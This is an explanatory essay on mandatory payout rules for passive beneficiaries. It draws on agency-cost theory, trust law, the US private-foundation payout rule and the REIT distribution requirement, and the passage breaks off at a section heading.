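# Mandatory payout rules as protection for people who live off wealth they do not manage

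## How a payout rule is meant to protect owners who do not manage their wealth

A mandatory payout rule requires whoever manages a pool of capital to pay a set part of it, or of its income, to people who do not manage it. For example, a trust deed may direct the trustee to pay a widow the income from her husband's estate. US tax law requires real estate investment trusts, companies that own property for their shareholders, to pay out 90 percent of taxable income in return for their tax status. Brazilian company law requires a minimum dividend, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. The newest versions are promises and bills to share the wealth that AI creates.

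A payout rule is meant to protect passive beneficiaries, who have a right to the returns on capital but take no part in managing it. The manager is whoever decides how to use the capital, such as a trustee, a board, a government or, conceivably, an AI system.

A woman who owns a thousandth of such a pool cannot tell from the accounts whether a poor year was bad luck or bad management, and her vote, if she has one, will not remove anybody. Easterbrook (1984), in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, traces this complaint to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book on the modern corporation described companies controlled by managers who did not own them. When there are thousands of investors, each rightly thinks that his own efforts can do little, and so stays passive.

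Owners' losses through this arrangement are called agency costs, a concept that Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined in *Theory of the Firm* and put at the centre of the theory of ownership. These costs include more than theft. In *Shareholder Dividend Options*, a 1995 law review article, Goshen counts what the owner spends on watching the manager, what the manager spends on making promises believable, and any loss that remains after both have done what they can.

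### Why the money left in the pool is the money at risk

A manager who raises money from outside has to show a bank the books before it lends, or give investors a reason to buy new shares. The manager faces no such scrutiny when using retained earnings, the profit kept in the pool instead of paid out.

US corporations financed 74.7 percent of their new investment between 1981 and 1991 from internally generated cash, by Goshen's figures, and over the same years they bought back more shares than they issued. Shareholders who think a company is keeping too much cannot expect help from a judge, because US courts leave dividends to the directors' business judgment unless there is fraud, bad faith or gross mismanagement. In the hundred years before Goshen wrote, no US court had ordered a management-controlled public company to raise the dividend on its common stock.

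*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) is still where economists start when explaining why managers keep cash they have no good use for. It defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, meaning every project worth more than it costs after allowing for what investors' money could earn elsewhere. The firm has no worthwhile use for this cash, so a manager who served the owners would pay it out. But paying it out shrinks what the manager controls, while keeping it lets the firm grow. Growth gives managers more power and higher pay, since pay tends to rise with sales, and it creates new posts into which middle managers can be promoted. The problem is worst in firms that earn far more than their costs, because they generate the most free cash flow and face the least discipline from competition.

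Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, consumption then fell, and the industry needed to shrink while it had plenty of cash. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept drilling, although by the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent on exploration and development produced future cash flows worth at most 90 cents and, by the lowest estimate, less than 60. They also bought businesses they knew little about, including a retailer (Mobil) and an office equipment maker (Exxon). The most telling evidence is that share prices tended to fall when an oil company announced more exploration, but to rise when industrial companies announced more investment. This evidence covers one industry in an unusual decade, so it does not establish how common the waste is.

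The amounts at stake can be very large. *Why Do Firms Pay Dividends?*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, looks at 25 of the largest long-standing dividend payers. Had these firms never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51 percent of their total assets, instead of the $160 billion they actually held.

Jensen did not think a generous dividend policy solved the problem. He called promises of a "permanent" dividend increase weak because managers can cut the dividend later. He preferred debt because a firm that borrows and gives the proceeds to its shareholders commits itself to future payments, and the lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it misses one. A mandatory payout rule is meant to make dividends more binding without the borrowing. One advantage over debt is that a payment set as a share of profit falls when profit falls, whereas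 interest does not and can bankrupt a sound firm in a bad year.

### Sending managers back to the market

Two years before Jensen, Easterbrook's *Two Agency-Cost Explanations of Dividends* made a different argument for payouts. A company that pays out its profit has to raise money from outside if it wants to build something. Bankers, analysts and the buyers of its new securities then examine its managers and their plans, and they can refuse or offer a low price. On this view, the cash matters less than the inspection that follows. The woman with her thousandth share need not understand the accounts if somebody who does is about to risk money on the company.

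A payout rule exposes managers to scrutiny from new investors only when they need to raise money, and many seldom do. Goshen cites an estimate that public companies sold additional shares on average once every 18.5 years. A mature company with few projects can pay out most of its profit and never return to the market. Its owners still benefit because the manager no longer controls the cash, but no new investors examine the company. Family trusts and state oil funds do not raise capital from investors, so the argument from outside scrutiny does not apply to their beneficiaries.

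Easterbrook also opposed compulsion. He argued in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* that founders who want a good price for their shares will offer whatever protections investors value, and that no single set of promises suits every firm. His best evidence was a study of 140 companies that moved their legal home to Delaware between 1927 and 1977. Delaware law gave managers the most freedom of any state, so share prices should have dropped if investors feared managers' discretion. Instead, they rose about 2.9 percent more than expected in the eighty days around the move.

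This is a good argument about people who know the terms when they buy shares and pay less when the promises are poor. It is much weaker for an heir, or for a resident of a state with an oil fund, because they never negotiated a price and usually cannot sell their claim and leave. They have the strongest case for a rule that the manager did not choose.

### The argument that payouts make no difference

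A more radical objection is that payout policy does not matter to owners at all. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1961, under assumptions they spelled out. The core of it is one line of bookkeeping:

payout = earnings − investment + money raised from new shares

If a company's earnings and investment are fixed, it has to sell a dollar of new shares for every extra dollar it pays out. Suppose a company will be worth $108 after making this year's investments. If it pays nothing, its owners hold shares worth $108. If it pays them $8 and sells $8 of new shares to fund the payout, the company is still worth $108, but new shareholders own $8 of it. The original owners have $100 in shares and $8 in cash, so they are exactly as rich as they would have been without the payout. An owner who wants cash from a company that pays none can make what Goshen calls a "homemade dividend" by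 selling a few shares.

Miller and Modigliani's theorem that dividend policy does not affect a firm's value is correct, but only under its assumptions. *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood*, a 2015 essay in Chicago Booth Review by the finance professor Douglas Diamond, stresses that they held the firm's real investments constant to isolate the effect of the dividend. Harry and Linda DeAngelo objected in 2006 that a firm can change its value to investors by simply sitting on extra cash. Diamond replies that sitting on cash is itself an investment decision, so the theorem never covered it. That seems right as a reading of the theorem, but it helps the case for payout rules. The managers Jensen describes invest worse when they have more cash, and the theorem does not apply once retaining cash changes how they invest.

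A homemade dividend works only if the owner has something to sell and a buyer will pay full value for it. The beneficiary of a trust often has nothing she can sell, and a buyer who expects the manager to waste money will deduct the expected waste from the price.

### Do owners with more power get paid more?

In *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World*, a 1998 working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2000, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues compare two explanations for why companies pay dividends. In the "outcome" model, companies pay because minority shareholders (those without control) can use legal powers, such as votes and lawsuits, to press insiders for cash. In the "substitute" model, insiders pay to build a reputation for treating shareholders decently, because they hope to sell more shares later. That reputation is most valuable where the law protects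 investors least. Companies should therefore pay more where shareholders have strong rights under the outcome model, and where rights are weak under the substitute model.

The team compared 4,000 companies in 33 countries, and the data favoured the outcome model: stronger rights went with higher payouts.

Their data covered only 1994 and left out share buybacks, the other main way of returning cash to owners. *Agency Conflicts and Corporate Payout Policies* (Bartram, Brown and colleagues, 2010) addressed both gaps with data on 29,610 firms in 43 countries from 2001 to 2006, and again supported the outcome model. It also found that payouts vary with a firm's own governance as well as the legal system, since companies controlled by insiders had payouts 3.6 percent lower than others. Fast-growing firms paid out much less where both the law and the firm's governance protected investors well,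 which suggests that owners are willing to wait for their money when they trust they can get it later.

The pattern may reflect culture more than law. In *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008) studied 6,982 firms in 41 countries and found that measures of national culture, such as individualism, explained dividends better than the origin of the legal system did. But law and culture overlap heavily, and their effects are hard to separate with only a few dozen countries.

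None of this tests a compulsory payout directly. Bartram and colleagues dropped seven countries, including Brazil, because their laws required dividends of more than a quarter of net income. But the comparison suggests that if payouts depend on the power to extract them, a rule that no beneficiary can enforce will not add much.

### The parts of a rule

A complete payout rule needs a base, a rate, a recipient, an enforcer and an amender. Suppose a rule requires a company to pay its shareholders 90 percent of its net profit each year. Net profit is the payout base, the quantity to which the percentage applies. The payout rate is 90 percent, and the shareholders are the recipients. The rule is incomplete because it lacks an enforcer, who can make the company pay, and an amender, who can change the rule.

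The rate gets most of the attention and is probably the hardest part to weaken quietly, because anyone can see a cut from 90 percent to 50. The base is easier to manipulate. Profit depends on accounting choices that the manager often makes. The market value of a fund that holds listed securities is harder to manipulate, but a rule that pays a percentage of market value can reduce the principal in years when the fund earns nothing. The list of recipients can grow until each share is small. The enforcer may be the beneficiary herself, a court, or a tax office that can impose a penalty. If the manager is the enforcer, the rule is just a statement of intent. Easterbrook similarly argues that investors believe a promise more readily the more automatic its enforcement.

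Easterbrook conceded that the hardest questions in corporate law concern amendments that managers make after they have investors' money, because scattered shareholders have neither the time nor the incentive to study each proposal. His remedy was to write limits on amendment into the company's founding document.

Whom a payout rule protects also depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum. A payout floor sets the least that the manager must pay out, which protects beneficiaries from a manager who hoards. A spending ceiling sets the most that anyone may take out, which protects creditors and future beneficiaries from people who want the money now. A low payout is therefore a warning sign under a floor but complies with a ceiling.

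Company law has traditionally focused on upper limits on dividends. Goshen notes that a leading US casebook devoted almost 90 percent of its section on dividends to these limits. The early history of the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur trader chartered in 1670, shows why. Morck and Yeung (2005) recount in *Dividend Taxation and Corporate Governance* that the company paid its first dividend in 1685, at 50 percent of book value, and continued to pay large dividends through 1690. The share price doubled, and six original members of the committee that ran the company sold all their shares and resigned. The dividends had drained the company, and the new shareholders, whom a minimum payout rule would not have helped, waited 28 years for another one.

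### What diversion costs, and how to measure erosion

Suppose a pool of 100 earns 8 percent a year, and the manager diverts a quarter of the earnings he does not pay out. With no payout, he retains all 8 in the first year, takes 2, and leaves 6 to compound. The capital grows at 6 percent a year and reaches 320.7 after 20 years, compared with 466.1 under an honest manager.

With a 90 percent payout, the owner receives 7.2 in the first year and 0.8 stays, of which the manager takes 0.2. The capital hardly grows, but the owner collects 152.5 over the 20 years. If she reinvests each payment at 8 percent, she ends with 456.5 in all, and her loss to the manager drops from about 145 to about 10.

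| Case, over 20 years | Paid to owner | Capital left | Diverted | Owner's total, payouts reinvested at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest manager, no payout | 0 | 466.1 | 0 | 466.1 |
| Manager diverts a quarter of what he retains, no payout | 0 | 320.7 | 73.6 | 320.7 |
| Same manager, 90 percent payout | 152.5 | 112.7 | 4.2 | 456.5 |
| Same manager and payout, padded costs | 112.7 | 109.4 | 44.9 | 364.5 |

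She does not need to find 8 percent elsewhere. About 3.2 percent is enough to beat leaving everything with this manager, because each dollar he retains loses a quarter of its value at once. If she keeps the payments in a drawer she ends with only 265.2 and would have done better without the rule. (If she lives on them, the comparison of final totals matters less to her.)

In the last row, the manager pads the costs before profit is counted, for example through inflated fees to a company he owns, and the padding takes a quarter of true earnings. In the first year the pool earns 8 and he reports 6. He pays out 90 percent of the 6, which is 5.4, and so complies with the rule. He takes the 2 in padding plus his usual quarter of the 0.6 he retains, for a total of 2.15, slightly more than he took in the first year with no payout rule and honest accounts. The rule still helps, since the same padding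 with no payout would leave the owner with 241.2. But it does not cover money taken out before profit is counted, so a manager who reports no profit owes no payout.

Erosion is the gap between what a rule as first written would have paid and what beneficiaries receive. In the padded case, the original rule would have paid 152.5 on true profit, but the owner received 112.7. Erosion is therefore 39.8, or 26 percent, even though the rate did not change. The same calculation applies when a legislature cuts the rate or a court narrows the base. With a spending ceiling, erosion is instead the amount withdrawn from the pool above the limit.

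The amount paid is usually on record, but the amount the original rule would have paid has to be estimated. The estimate depends on how one interprets the original meaning of the base, and it has to account for the fact that larger payouts in early years would have left a smaller pool to pay from later. Not every gap between the two amounts means the beneficiaries were wronged, since a board that halves a payout after a crash may be saving the principal that next year's payout depends on.

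## Private trusts and foundations that must pay out

One of the oldest payout rules is a clause in a will. A man leaves his estate to a trustee, who must pay the income to his widow for life and give the principal to his children after her death. Lawyers call this an income trust and the children remainder beneficiaries, because they take what remains. The payout base is the trust's income, the payout rate is 100 percent, and the widow can sue a trustee who withholds her money.

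The children want the investments to grow in value. A bond that pays 5 percent a year and never rises in value gives the widow everything it earns. If the trustee instead buys a share that pays no dividend and doubles in ten years, the whole gain goes to the children and she gets nothing. The deed requires the trustee to pay out all the income, but the amount of income depends on which investments the trustee chooses.

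### The US marital trust

The United States taxes large estates at death, but an estate can deduct whatever passes to the surviving spouse, which defers the tax until the spouse dies. Section 2056(b)(7) of the Internal Revenue Code extends the deduction to property in a trust that the spouse does not control, but only if the spouse has a right to all the income, payable at least once a year (statutory text reproduced by Tax Notes).

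The estate can deduct the trust only if nobody has the power to give any of the property to anyone other than the spouse while the spouse is alive. The Treasury's regulation, *Election with respect to life estate for surviving spouse*, in the 2010 Code of Federal Regulations, gives examples. If the trustee may spend $5,000 a year on the couple's young child, the estate loses the deduction on the entire trust. A clause that ends the spouse's income on remarriage has the same effect. If the deed gives the spouse half the income from a $500,000 trust, the estate can deduct at most $250,000.

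Judges have read literally the condition that the spouse be entitled to all the income. In *Nicholson v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1990), a husband had left his wife as much of the trust's income as she might need to keep up her usual standard of living. The U.S. Tax Court held that this did not entitle her to all of it, so the estate could not take the marital deduction.

The tax office is a strong enforcer, but mainly of the deed's terms. The executor claims the deduction on the estate's tax return, and the test is whether those terms give the spouse the required rights. If the trustee is late with a payment ten years later, the widow has to take him to court herself. She may also have the power to make the trustee sell idle property and buy something that produces income, as in several of the regulation's examples. This helps if the trust holds vacant land, but probably much less if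 it holds shares with small dividends, because they already produce some income.

### How growth assets shrink the widow's income

Trust accounting traditionally treats dividends, interest and rents as income, and the proceeds of selling an asset as principal. If a trust pays its income to a widow and leaves the principal to the children, a trustee who sells bonds and buys growth shares cuts her payments even if the trust rises in value. He may simply be seeking the best total return, which is the sum of income and growth, without meaning to harm her or favour the children.

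The cut is now large because dividends are so low. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a dividend yield of 1.12 percent at the end of April 2026 (Watts 2026, *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026*). The data page *S&P 500 Dividend Yield* estimates 1.10 percent for early November, against a long-run mean of 4.20 percent. Share buybacks do not help the widow, because the proceeds from shares a trust sells in a buyback traditionally belong to the principal.

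If a $10 million trust holds shares that yield 1.3 percent, a widow entitled to its income receives $130,000 in the first year. That is about 69 percent less than the $420,000 she would have received under the same deed at the long-run mean yield of 4.2 percent.

A unitrust avoids the problem by paying a fixed percentage of the trust's market value each year, whatever mix of dividends and growth the investments produce. At 4 percent, the widow receives $400,000 in the first year, and the trustee sells some shares if the dividends fall short.

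The table shows what happens to the $10 million over 20 years if the investments earn a total return of 7 percent a year and the trustee pays the widow at the end of each year, based on the trust's value at the start of that year.

| Payout rule | First year's payment | 20th year's payment | Total paid to widow | Principal left for children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividends only, 1.3 percent | $130,000 | $373,000 | $4.6 million | $30.3 million |
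| 3 percent unitrust | $300,000 | $632,000 | $8.9 million | $21.9 million |
| 4 percent unitrust | $400,000 | $701,000 | $10.7 million | $18.1 million |
| 5 percent unitrust | $500,000 | $728,000 | $12.1 million | $14.9 million |

A 4 percent unitrust would have paid $400,000 in the first year. The dividends grow with the principal, but they don't pass that amount until the 22nd year, when a widow who was 70 at the start would be 91.

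A unitrust can draw down the principal in bad years, and the widow's payment falls when the market does. If the $10 million drops to $7 million, her payment drops from $400,000 to $280,000. Many trusts limit the drop by averaging the value over several years. With a three-year average of $10 million, $10 million and $7 million, she would receive $360,000. If the trust's main asset is a family company rather than listed shares, her payment also depends on an appraisal that the trustee commissioned.

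### What the tax rules accept as income

A marital trust could not simply switch to a unitrust paying 4 percent of market value while tax law required it to pay "all the income", because 4 percent might be less than the trust's dividends and interest. State legislatures began to redefine trust income anyway, as trustees moved toward investing for total return. The US Treasury settled the tax treatment with the IRS's *Definition of Income for Trust Purposes* (2004).

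Under the resulting regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, a state law divides a trust's total return reasonably if it defines income as between 3 and 5 percent of market value. During the consultation, two commenters asked the Treasury to accept any percentage a state chose. The Treasury declined, saying the figure should approximate the income earned over a long period with very different economic conditions. The lower limit matters most to the widow because a trust using this method pays her at least $300,000 on $10 million.

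The Treasury also accepted a looser method, the trustee's power to adjust. The trustee first divides receipts into income and principal in the traditional way. If the result is unfair to one side, he can move money between the two. With dividends of $130,000, he might transfer $270,000 of gains to the widow's account, bringing her total to $400,000, the same as under the 4 percent unitrust. State laws generally allow this when the trustee invests under a modern prudent-investor standard, the deed measures her payment by "income", and he cannot otherwise treat both sides impartially.

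The power to adjust gives the widow no guaranteed amount. She has to persuade the trustee to use it in her favor, and where state law allows, he can also use it to move dividends and interest into principal. A unitrust gives her an amount she can check against the year's valuation. The power to adjust handles unusual cases better, such as a year in which a company sells half its business and pays out the proceeds as one enormous dividend.

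The tax rules are stricter with the person who writes the deed. A deed could promise the spouse all the income but define dividends and interest as principal, leaving her almost no income. The regulation generally gives no effect to such a definition, and few payout rules protect the amount they apply to as carefully. The IRS said in 2004 that it would respect a transfer of traditional income to principal only where state law specifically authorised it, and that a court order covering a single trust was not enough.

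### Thellusson's will and the law against hoarding

All of these rules start from a deed that requires the trustee to pay somebody, but a deed can also forbid any payment for decades. The most famous attempt to do this was the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the case in detail.

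Thellusson died in 1797, leaving about £800,000. He gave his widow a little over £2,000 a year and each of his six children a legacy. The remaining £600,000 or so went to trustees, who had to reinvest all the income in land until all his sons, grandsons and grandsons' descendants who were alive or in the womb at his death had died. The eldest male descendant in each son's line would then take a third. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could benefit from the accumulated fund.

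The family sued within nine months. English law already limited how long a gift of property could be delayed. Under the rule against perpetuities, a future interest had to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone living when the gift was made. Thellusson's lawyers had drafted the will to comply. In 1799 Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will unkind and illiberal but upheld it in *Thellusson v Woodford*. The House of Lords dismissed the family's appeal in 1805.

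Scottish judges had been less tolerant of a similar scheme. In 1752 the Court of Session struck down the settlements of John M'Culloch, a landowner who wanted trustees to use his rents to buy more land for 60 years after he and his wife died. According to the report of the case, the objection was that his heirs might have a great estate after some generations but starve in the meantime.

Loughborough took the matter to Parliament, which passed the Accumulations Act in July 1800. Members of both houses worried about heirs left with nothing and also feared that such trusts would accumulate enough land to threaten the state. Money at 5 percent compound interest grows about thirtyfold in 70 years, and one estimate in the litigation put the eventual fund above £19 million.

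The Act let a settlor, the person who creates a trust, order the accumulation of income for one of four periods:

- the settlor's own life;
- 21 years from the settlor's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death; or
- the childhood of anyone who would receive the income if they were an adult.

The courts soon held that an order to accumulate income for longer than the Act allowed was void only for the excess period. Income from that period went to whoever would have received it without the order. The Act was thus a payout rule without a percentage, because trustees could keep all the income for a time but then had to stop. Thellusson's trustees would have had to stop in about 1818, but the Act did not apply to his will, and they continued until 1856.

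Reinvested at 5 percent for 59 years, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million, but in 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million. The litigation, which writers have blamed for this, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. If the trust had paid those costs evenly over the whole period, they and the lost interest on them would explain less than a tenth of the shortfall. The assumed 5 percent return was also optimistic. By Lord Brougham's account, the estate produced about £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, or about 3.3 percent, and only about £22,000 in 1831. Three generations went without the income, and their successors received a fund that had not grown.

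Section 13 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* removed the restrictions on accumulating income for most new English trusts from 6 April 2010. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the old rules still apply to older trusts and to trusts under wills made before that date, and a charity can generally accumulate income for only 21 years. A new family trust can accumulate income for its whole term, which the Act allows to last 125 years. Over that time, money compounding at 5 percent a year would in theory grow to 445 times its original amount.

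The main complaint against the old restrictions was practical. The Scottish Law Commission, writing about the version then still in force in Scotland, thought them so technical that people broke them by accident. It also thought there was little reason left to fear landed families becoming too powerful, but it took seriously the objection that the dead should not dictate how later generations use property. It suggested letting a court change a long trust after circumstances had materially changed. A beneficiary would have to bring a case and win it to get that change, whereas the 1800 Act stopped the hoarding automatically.

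### Discretionary trusts and decanting

Most of this history matters less to a settlor who never promises a payment. In a discretionary trust the trustee decides which members of a group receive money, how much and when, so none of them can demand a fixed share. For example, a grandmother might name her four grandchildren and let the trustee pay for one's surgery and another's university.

This flexibility is a large part of the appeal, because the settlor cannot know who will fall ill or get rich. Discretion also helps protect the money from creditors and divorcing spouses, who can pursue what a beneficiary has a right to receive but usually have a much harder time reaching what a trustee merely may pay. Some settlors also dislike the idea of a 19-year-old receiving a large cheque every year regardless of behaviour. Tax law gives settlors less reason to promise all the income outside the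 marital trust. A husband gives up the marital deduction if he leaves his widow's payments to the trustee's discretion, but a gift in trust for grandchildren does not qualify for that deduction anyway.

A trustee who pays out nothing in a given year may be acting properly, and the beneficiary has no base or rate by which to show otherwise. She can complain that he failed to consider her needs or acted in bad faith, but either is far harder to prove than a missed payment.

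Even a written promise may not last, because in much of the United States a trustee can rewrite a trust by decanting it. A trustee who has the power to pay principal to or for a beneficiary uses that power to transfer the assets to a new trust for her benefit, with different terms. New York passed the first state statute on decanting in 1992, and many other states have followed.

Suppose a trust deed entitles a daughter to a third of the principal at 30. At 28 she is heavily in debt, and her creditors expect to collect from that payment. The trustee decants the trust, moving its assets into another trust that omits the payment at 30, so the creditors can't reach the money. She may be grateful, but a trustee who only wanted to keep managing the money and collecting fees on it could do the same. Statutes commonly require the trustee to notify her but not to get her consent.

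The main safeguard is in the Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model law published in 2015 for states to adopt. It bars a trustee from taking away a current, unconditional right to yearly income or to a yearly percentage of the trust's value. It also protects the terms that qualified a trust for a marital deduction. A widow already receiving her income is therefore fairly safe under that law. But if a person's right begins at a future age, the trustee whom the payout rule was supposed to bind can remove it before then.

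### The 5 percent rule for private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one family or company and makes grants to other charities. No particular person has a right to its money, so no beneficiary can sue when it pays out too little. The donor may take a tax deduction immediately, but without a payout rule the public could wait forever for the benefit. Congress addressed this in 1969 by adding section 4942 to the tax code and having the IRS enforce it.

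The original rule required a foundation to distribute its net income or a percentage of its assets' market value, whichever was higher. According to amendment notes printed with *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* in the 2015 U.S. Code, the percentage was 7 for 1970, and the Treasury set the rate after that. The rule handled growth assets well, because a foundation full of shares that paid no dividends still had to distribute a percentage of their value. If a foundation instead held mostly high-interest bonds, it had to distribute all the interest.

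Congress then weakened the rule twice. In 1976 it replaced the variable percentage with a fixed 5 percent. In 1981 it deleted the requirement to pay out net income when that was higher. For a foundation with $100 million in bonds yielding 12 percent, the second change cut the required payout from roughly $12 million to $5 million.

The 1981 change had a respectable reason. If prices rise 9 percent a year, a bond yielding 12 percent earns only about 3 percent in real terms, and a foundation that pays out the full 12 is giving away principal. But Congress permanently removed the income-based requirement in response to temporary high inflation. The change also left market value as the only base for the payout, at a lower rate than Congress first set.

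The base is fairly hard to manipulate. Foundations value listed securities monthly. They can claim a discount for a block of shares too large to sell quickly, but only up to 10 percent. They exclude property used directly for charity, such as a museum building, and debt taken on to buy the investments. They then subtract certain taxes owed for the year, including the tax on investment income.

A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required amount. If it then falls $1 million short, it owes a tax of 30 percent, or $300,000. If it still hasn't distributed the money when the tax office sends a formal notice or assesses the tax, it owes another 100 percent, or $1 million. Congress doubled the first penalty from 15 percent in 2006, and the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* still set it at 30 percent when checked in February 2026. A foundation that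 makes an honest mistake in valuing its assets can avoid the penalty if it corrects the mistake promptly.

Hardly any foundation has a reason to risk this, because many kinds of spending count as payments. Besides grants, a foundation can count salaries, rent and other reasonable administrative costs of its charitable work. In 1984 Congress limited how much grant-making overhead could count, but that limit is no longer in the statute. Money set aside for a particular project can also count if the foundation will spend it within five years and meets certain other conditions.

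The largest gap is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, takes the deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement. Under Section 4942, a grant from one private foundation to another counts toward the required payout only if the second foundation passes the money on by the end of the next year. The section also restricts grants to organisations that the foundation or its insiders control, but it does not mention donor-advised funds. A foundation can therefore meet its obligation by moving money into an account that its own directors advise on, and the money can stay there.

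Ignoring taxes, a foundation with $100 million and a 5 percent payout requirement owes $5 million. If it spends $700,000 on staff and offices, puts $1.3 million into a donor-advised fund and grants $3 million to working charities, it has complied, but only 3 percent of its assets has reached a charity that will spend it. Some of the overheads may be justified, because careful grant-making needs staff. The transfer to the donor-advised fund is harder to defend as a payout until somebody uses the money.

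Reformers have tried to close these gaps, with little success. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have restricted how foundations count grants to donor-advised funds and payments to family members, but it did not pass. In May 2025 the House of Representatives instead voted to raise the tax on foundations' investment income from 1.39 percent to as much as 10 percent for the largest. The Senate dropped the increase before the wider tax bill became law in July.

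That proposal would have weakened the payout rule, because a foundation subtracts this tax from what it must distribute. A $10 billion foundation with $700 million of taxable investment income would have owed about $60 million more in tax, which would have reduced the minimum it had to pay out to charity by the same amount.

### Does the floor work as a ceiling?

A foundation may legally pay out 10 percent or spend everything this year, but the law treats payment above the minimum as an advance on future required payouts. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* explains that a foundation can carry the excess forward for five years. If a $100 million foundation distributes $8 million during a recession, it can use the extra $3 million to cut the next year's required payout from $5 million to $2 million. The carry-forward makes a foundation more willing to respond to an emergency,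 but it also means that one generous year does not necessarily raise the total paid out over several years.

Some large foundations do not treat 5 percent as an upper limit. The MacArthur Foundation said in 2025 that it would raise its payout to at least 6 percent for two years, in response to cuts in federal funding. The same year, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion and close by the end of 2045. MacArthur's decision to announce a rise to 6 percent suggests that trustees see something near 5 percent as normal, but it doesn't show that the law is the cause. A board that wants its foundation to last forever might choose about 5 percent without any rule, because long-run investment returns will not support much more.

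One argument for letting foundations last indefinitely is that they can respond to problems nobody can foresee. A foundation created in 1920, for example, could not have planned for AIDS. Permanent foundations can also support slow work, such as basic research, without making grantees find a new funder every few years, and they can keep giving when a recession cuts other donations. Their boards argue that a higher payout now would leave less money for these later uses.

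The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose two foundations each start with $100 million and earn 7 percent a year, with inflation at 3 percent. The first pays out 5 percent a year and the second 7 percent. In today's money, the second gives more each year until the 18th, when its principal has shrunk so much that the first gives more. The first foundation's total giving overtakes the second's in the 41st year. After 50 years, the first has given about $199 million and still holds $61 million, while the second has given about $186 million and holds $23 million.

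Those totals count a dollar given in 2076 as equal to a dollar given now, but for much charitable work the benefits of early grants can compound too. A child vaccinated today grows up and earns a living, and an epidemic stopped early costs far less than one stopped late. The public has also already given up tax revenue in return for the gift. And a foundation that keeps its principal keeps its managers in their jobs, which brings back the agency cost of money that stays in the pool, but with no owner to object. The strength of the argument for permanence depends on whether the foundation can name work that is better done later or is mainly preserving itself.

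## Real estate investment trusts: the 90 percent rule

A real estate investment trust (REIT) is a company that raises money from the public and invests it in property, such as shopping centres, warehouses, phone towers and prisons. Unlike a foundation, which has no owner who can object when it keeps too much, a REIT has thousands of owners, who chose to buy its shares and can sell them. *A Theory of the REIT* (Oh and Verstein, 2024) reports that US REITs hold more than $4.5 trillion in assets and that almost half of American households own some of their stock, directly or through funds.

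Companies choose to become REITs to save tax. If an ordinary company earns $100 and distributes it at once, it pays $21 in corporate tax, and a shareholder in the top bracket pays $15.80 on the remaining $79, for a total of $36.80. A REIT can deduct its dividends from its taxable income, so it pays no corporate tax on what it distributes, and the same shareholder pays at most $29.60 on the full $100.

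In return, the company accepts restrictions. At least 75 percent of its assets must be real estate, cash or government securities, and most of its income must come from passive sources such as rent and mortgage interest. It needs at least 100 shareholders, and the five largest cannot together own more than half of it. It also has to pass a payout test, which the Internal Revenue Code sets out roughly like this:

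minimum dividend = 90% × taxable income − excess noncash income

Taxable income here means income before the deduction for dividends, excluding net capital gains. The full formula also adds 90 percent of the after-tax income from foreclosed property. Excess noncash income is the amount by which certain items that count as income but bring in no money, such as forgiven debt, exceed 5 percent of taxable income. If a REIT has taxable income of 100, of which 15 is forgiven debt, the excess is 10, which reduces the minimum dividend from 90 to 80.

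A REIT that pays exactly the 90 percent minimum still owes corporate tax on the income it keeps. With taxable income of 40, it pays a dividend of 36 and owes 21 percent of the other 4, or 0.84. If it pays only 35, it loses its REIT status and its entire deduction for dividends, so it owes 21 percent of 40, or 8.4. It generally cannot regain that status for another four years. If its income stays the same, a shortfall of 1 could cost it 42 in tax over five years. By comparison, a foundation that underpays by 1 owes a first penalty of 0.30.

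### Late payments and honest mistakes

The penalty is severe, and a REIT could incur it by accident because it may not know its exact taxable income until well after the year has ended. The Internal Revenue Code's *Dividends paid by real estate investment trust after close of taxable year* lets a REIT count a dividend for the earlier year if it declares the dividend before its tax return is due and pays it within 12 months of the year's end.

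A 4 percent excise tax discourages REITs from using this extra time too freely. By the end of each calendar year, a REIT should have distributed 85 percent of that year's ordinary income and 95 percent of its net capital gains, and the tax applies to any shortfall. Suppose a REIT with taxable income of 40 pays 20 by December and another 20 the following summer. It passes the 90 percent test, but its payments by December are 14 short of the required 34, so it owes 0.56. A dividend that it declares in the last three months of the year and pays in January counts as a December payment.

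A REIT can also get relief after an audit. If the tax office decides that its income was 50 rather than 40, the minimum dividend rises from 36 to 45. The Internal Revenue Code's *Deduction for deficiency dividends* lets the REIT pay the missing 9 now and deduct it from the earlier year's income. The Treasury can waive the 90 percent test for a REIT that failed it only because of distributions it had already made to satisfy the excise tax.

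These provisions mostly affect when shareholders receive the money and do little to reduce the amount. The deficiency dividend even helps shareholders, because the trust corrects its mistake by paying them.

### How the rate changed, and what Congress wanted

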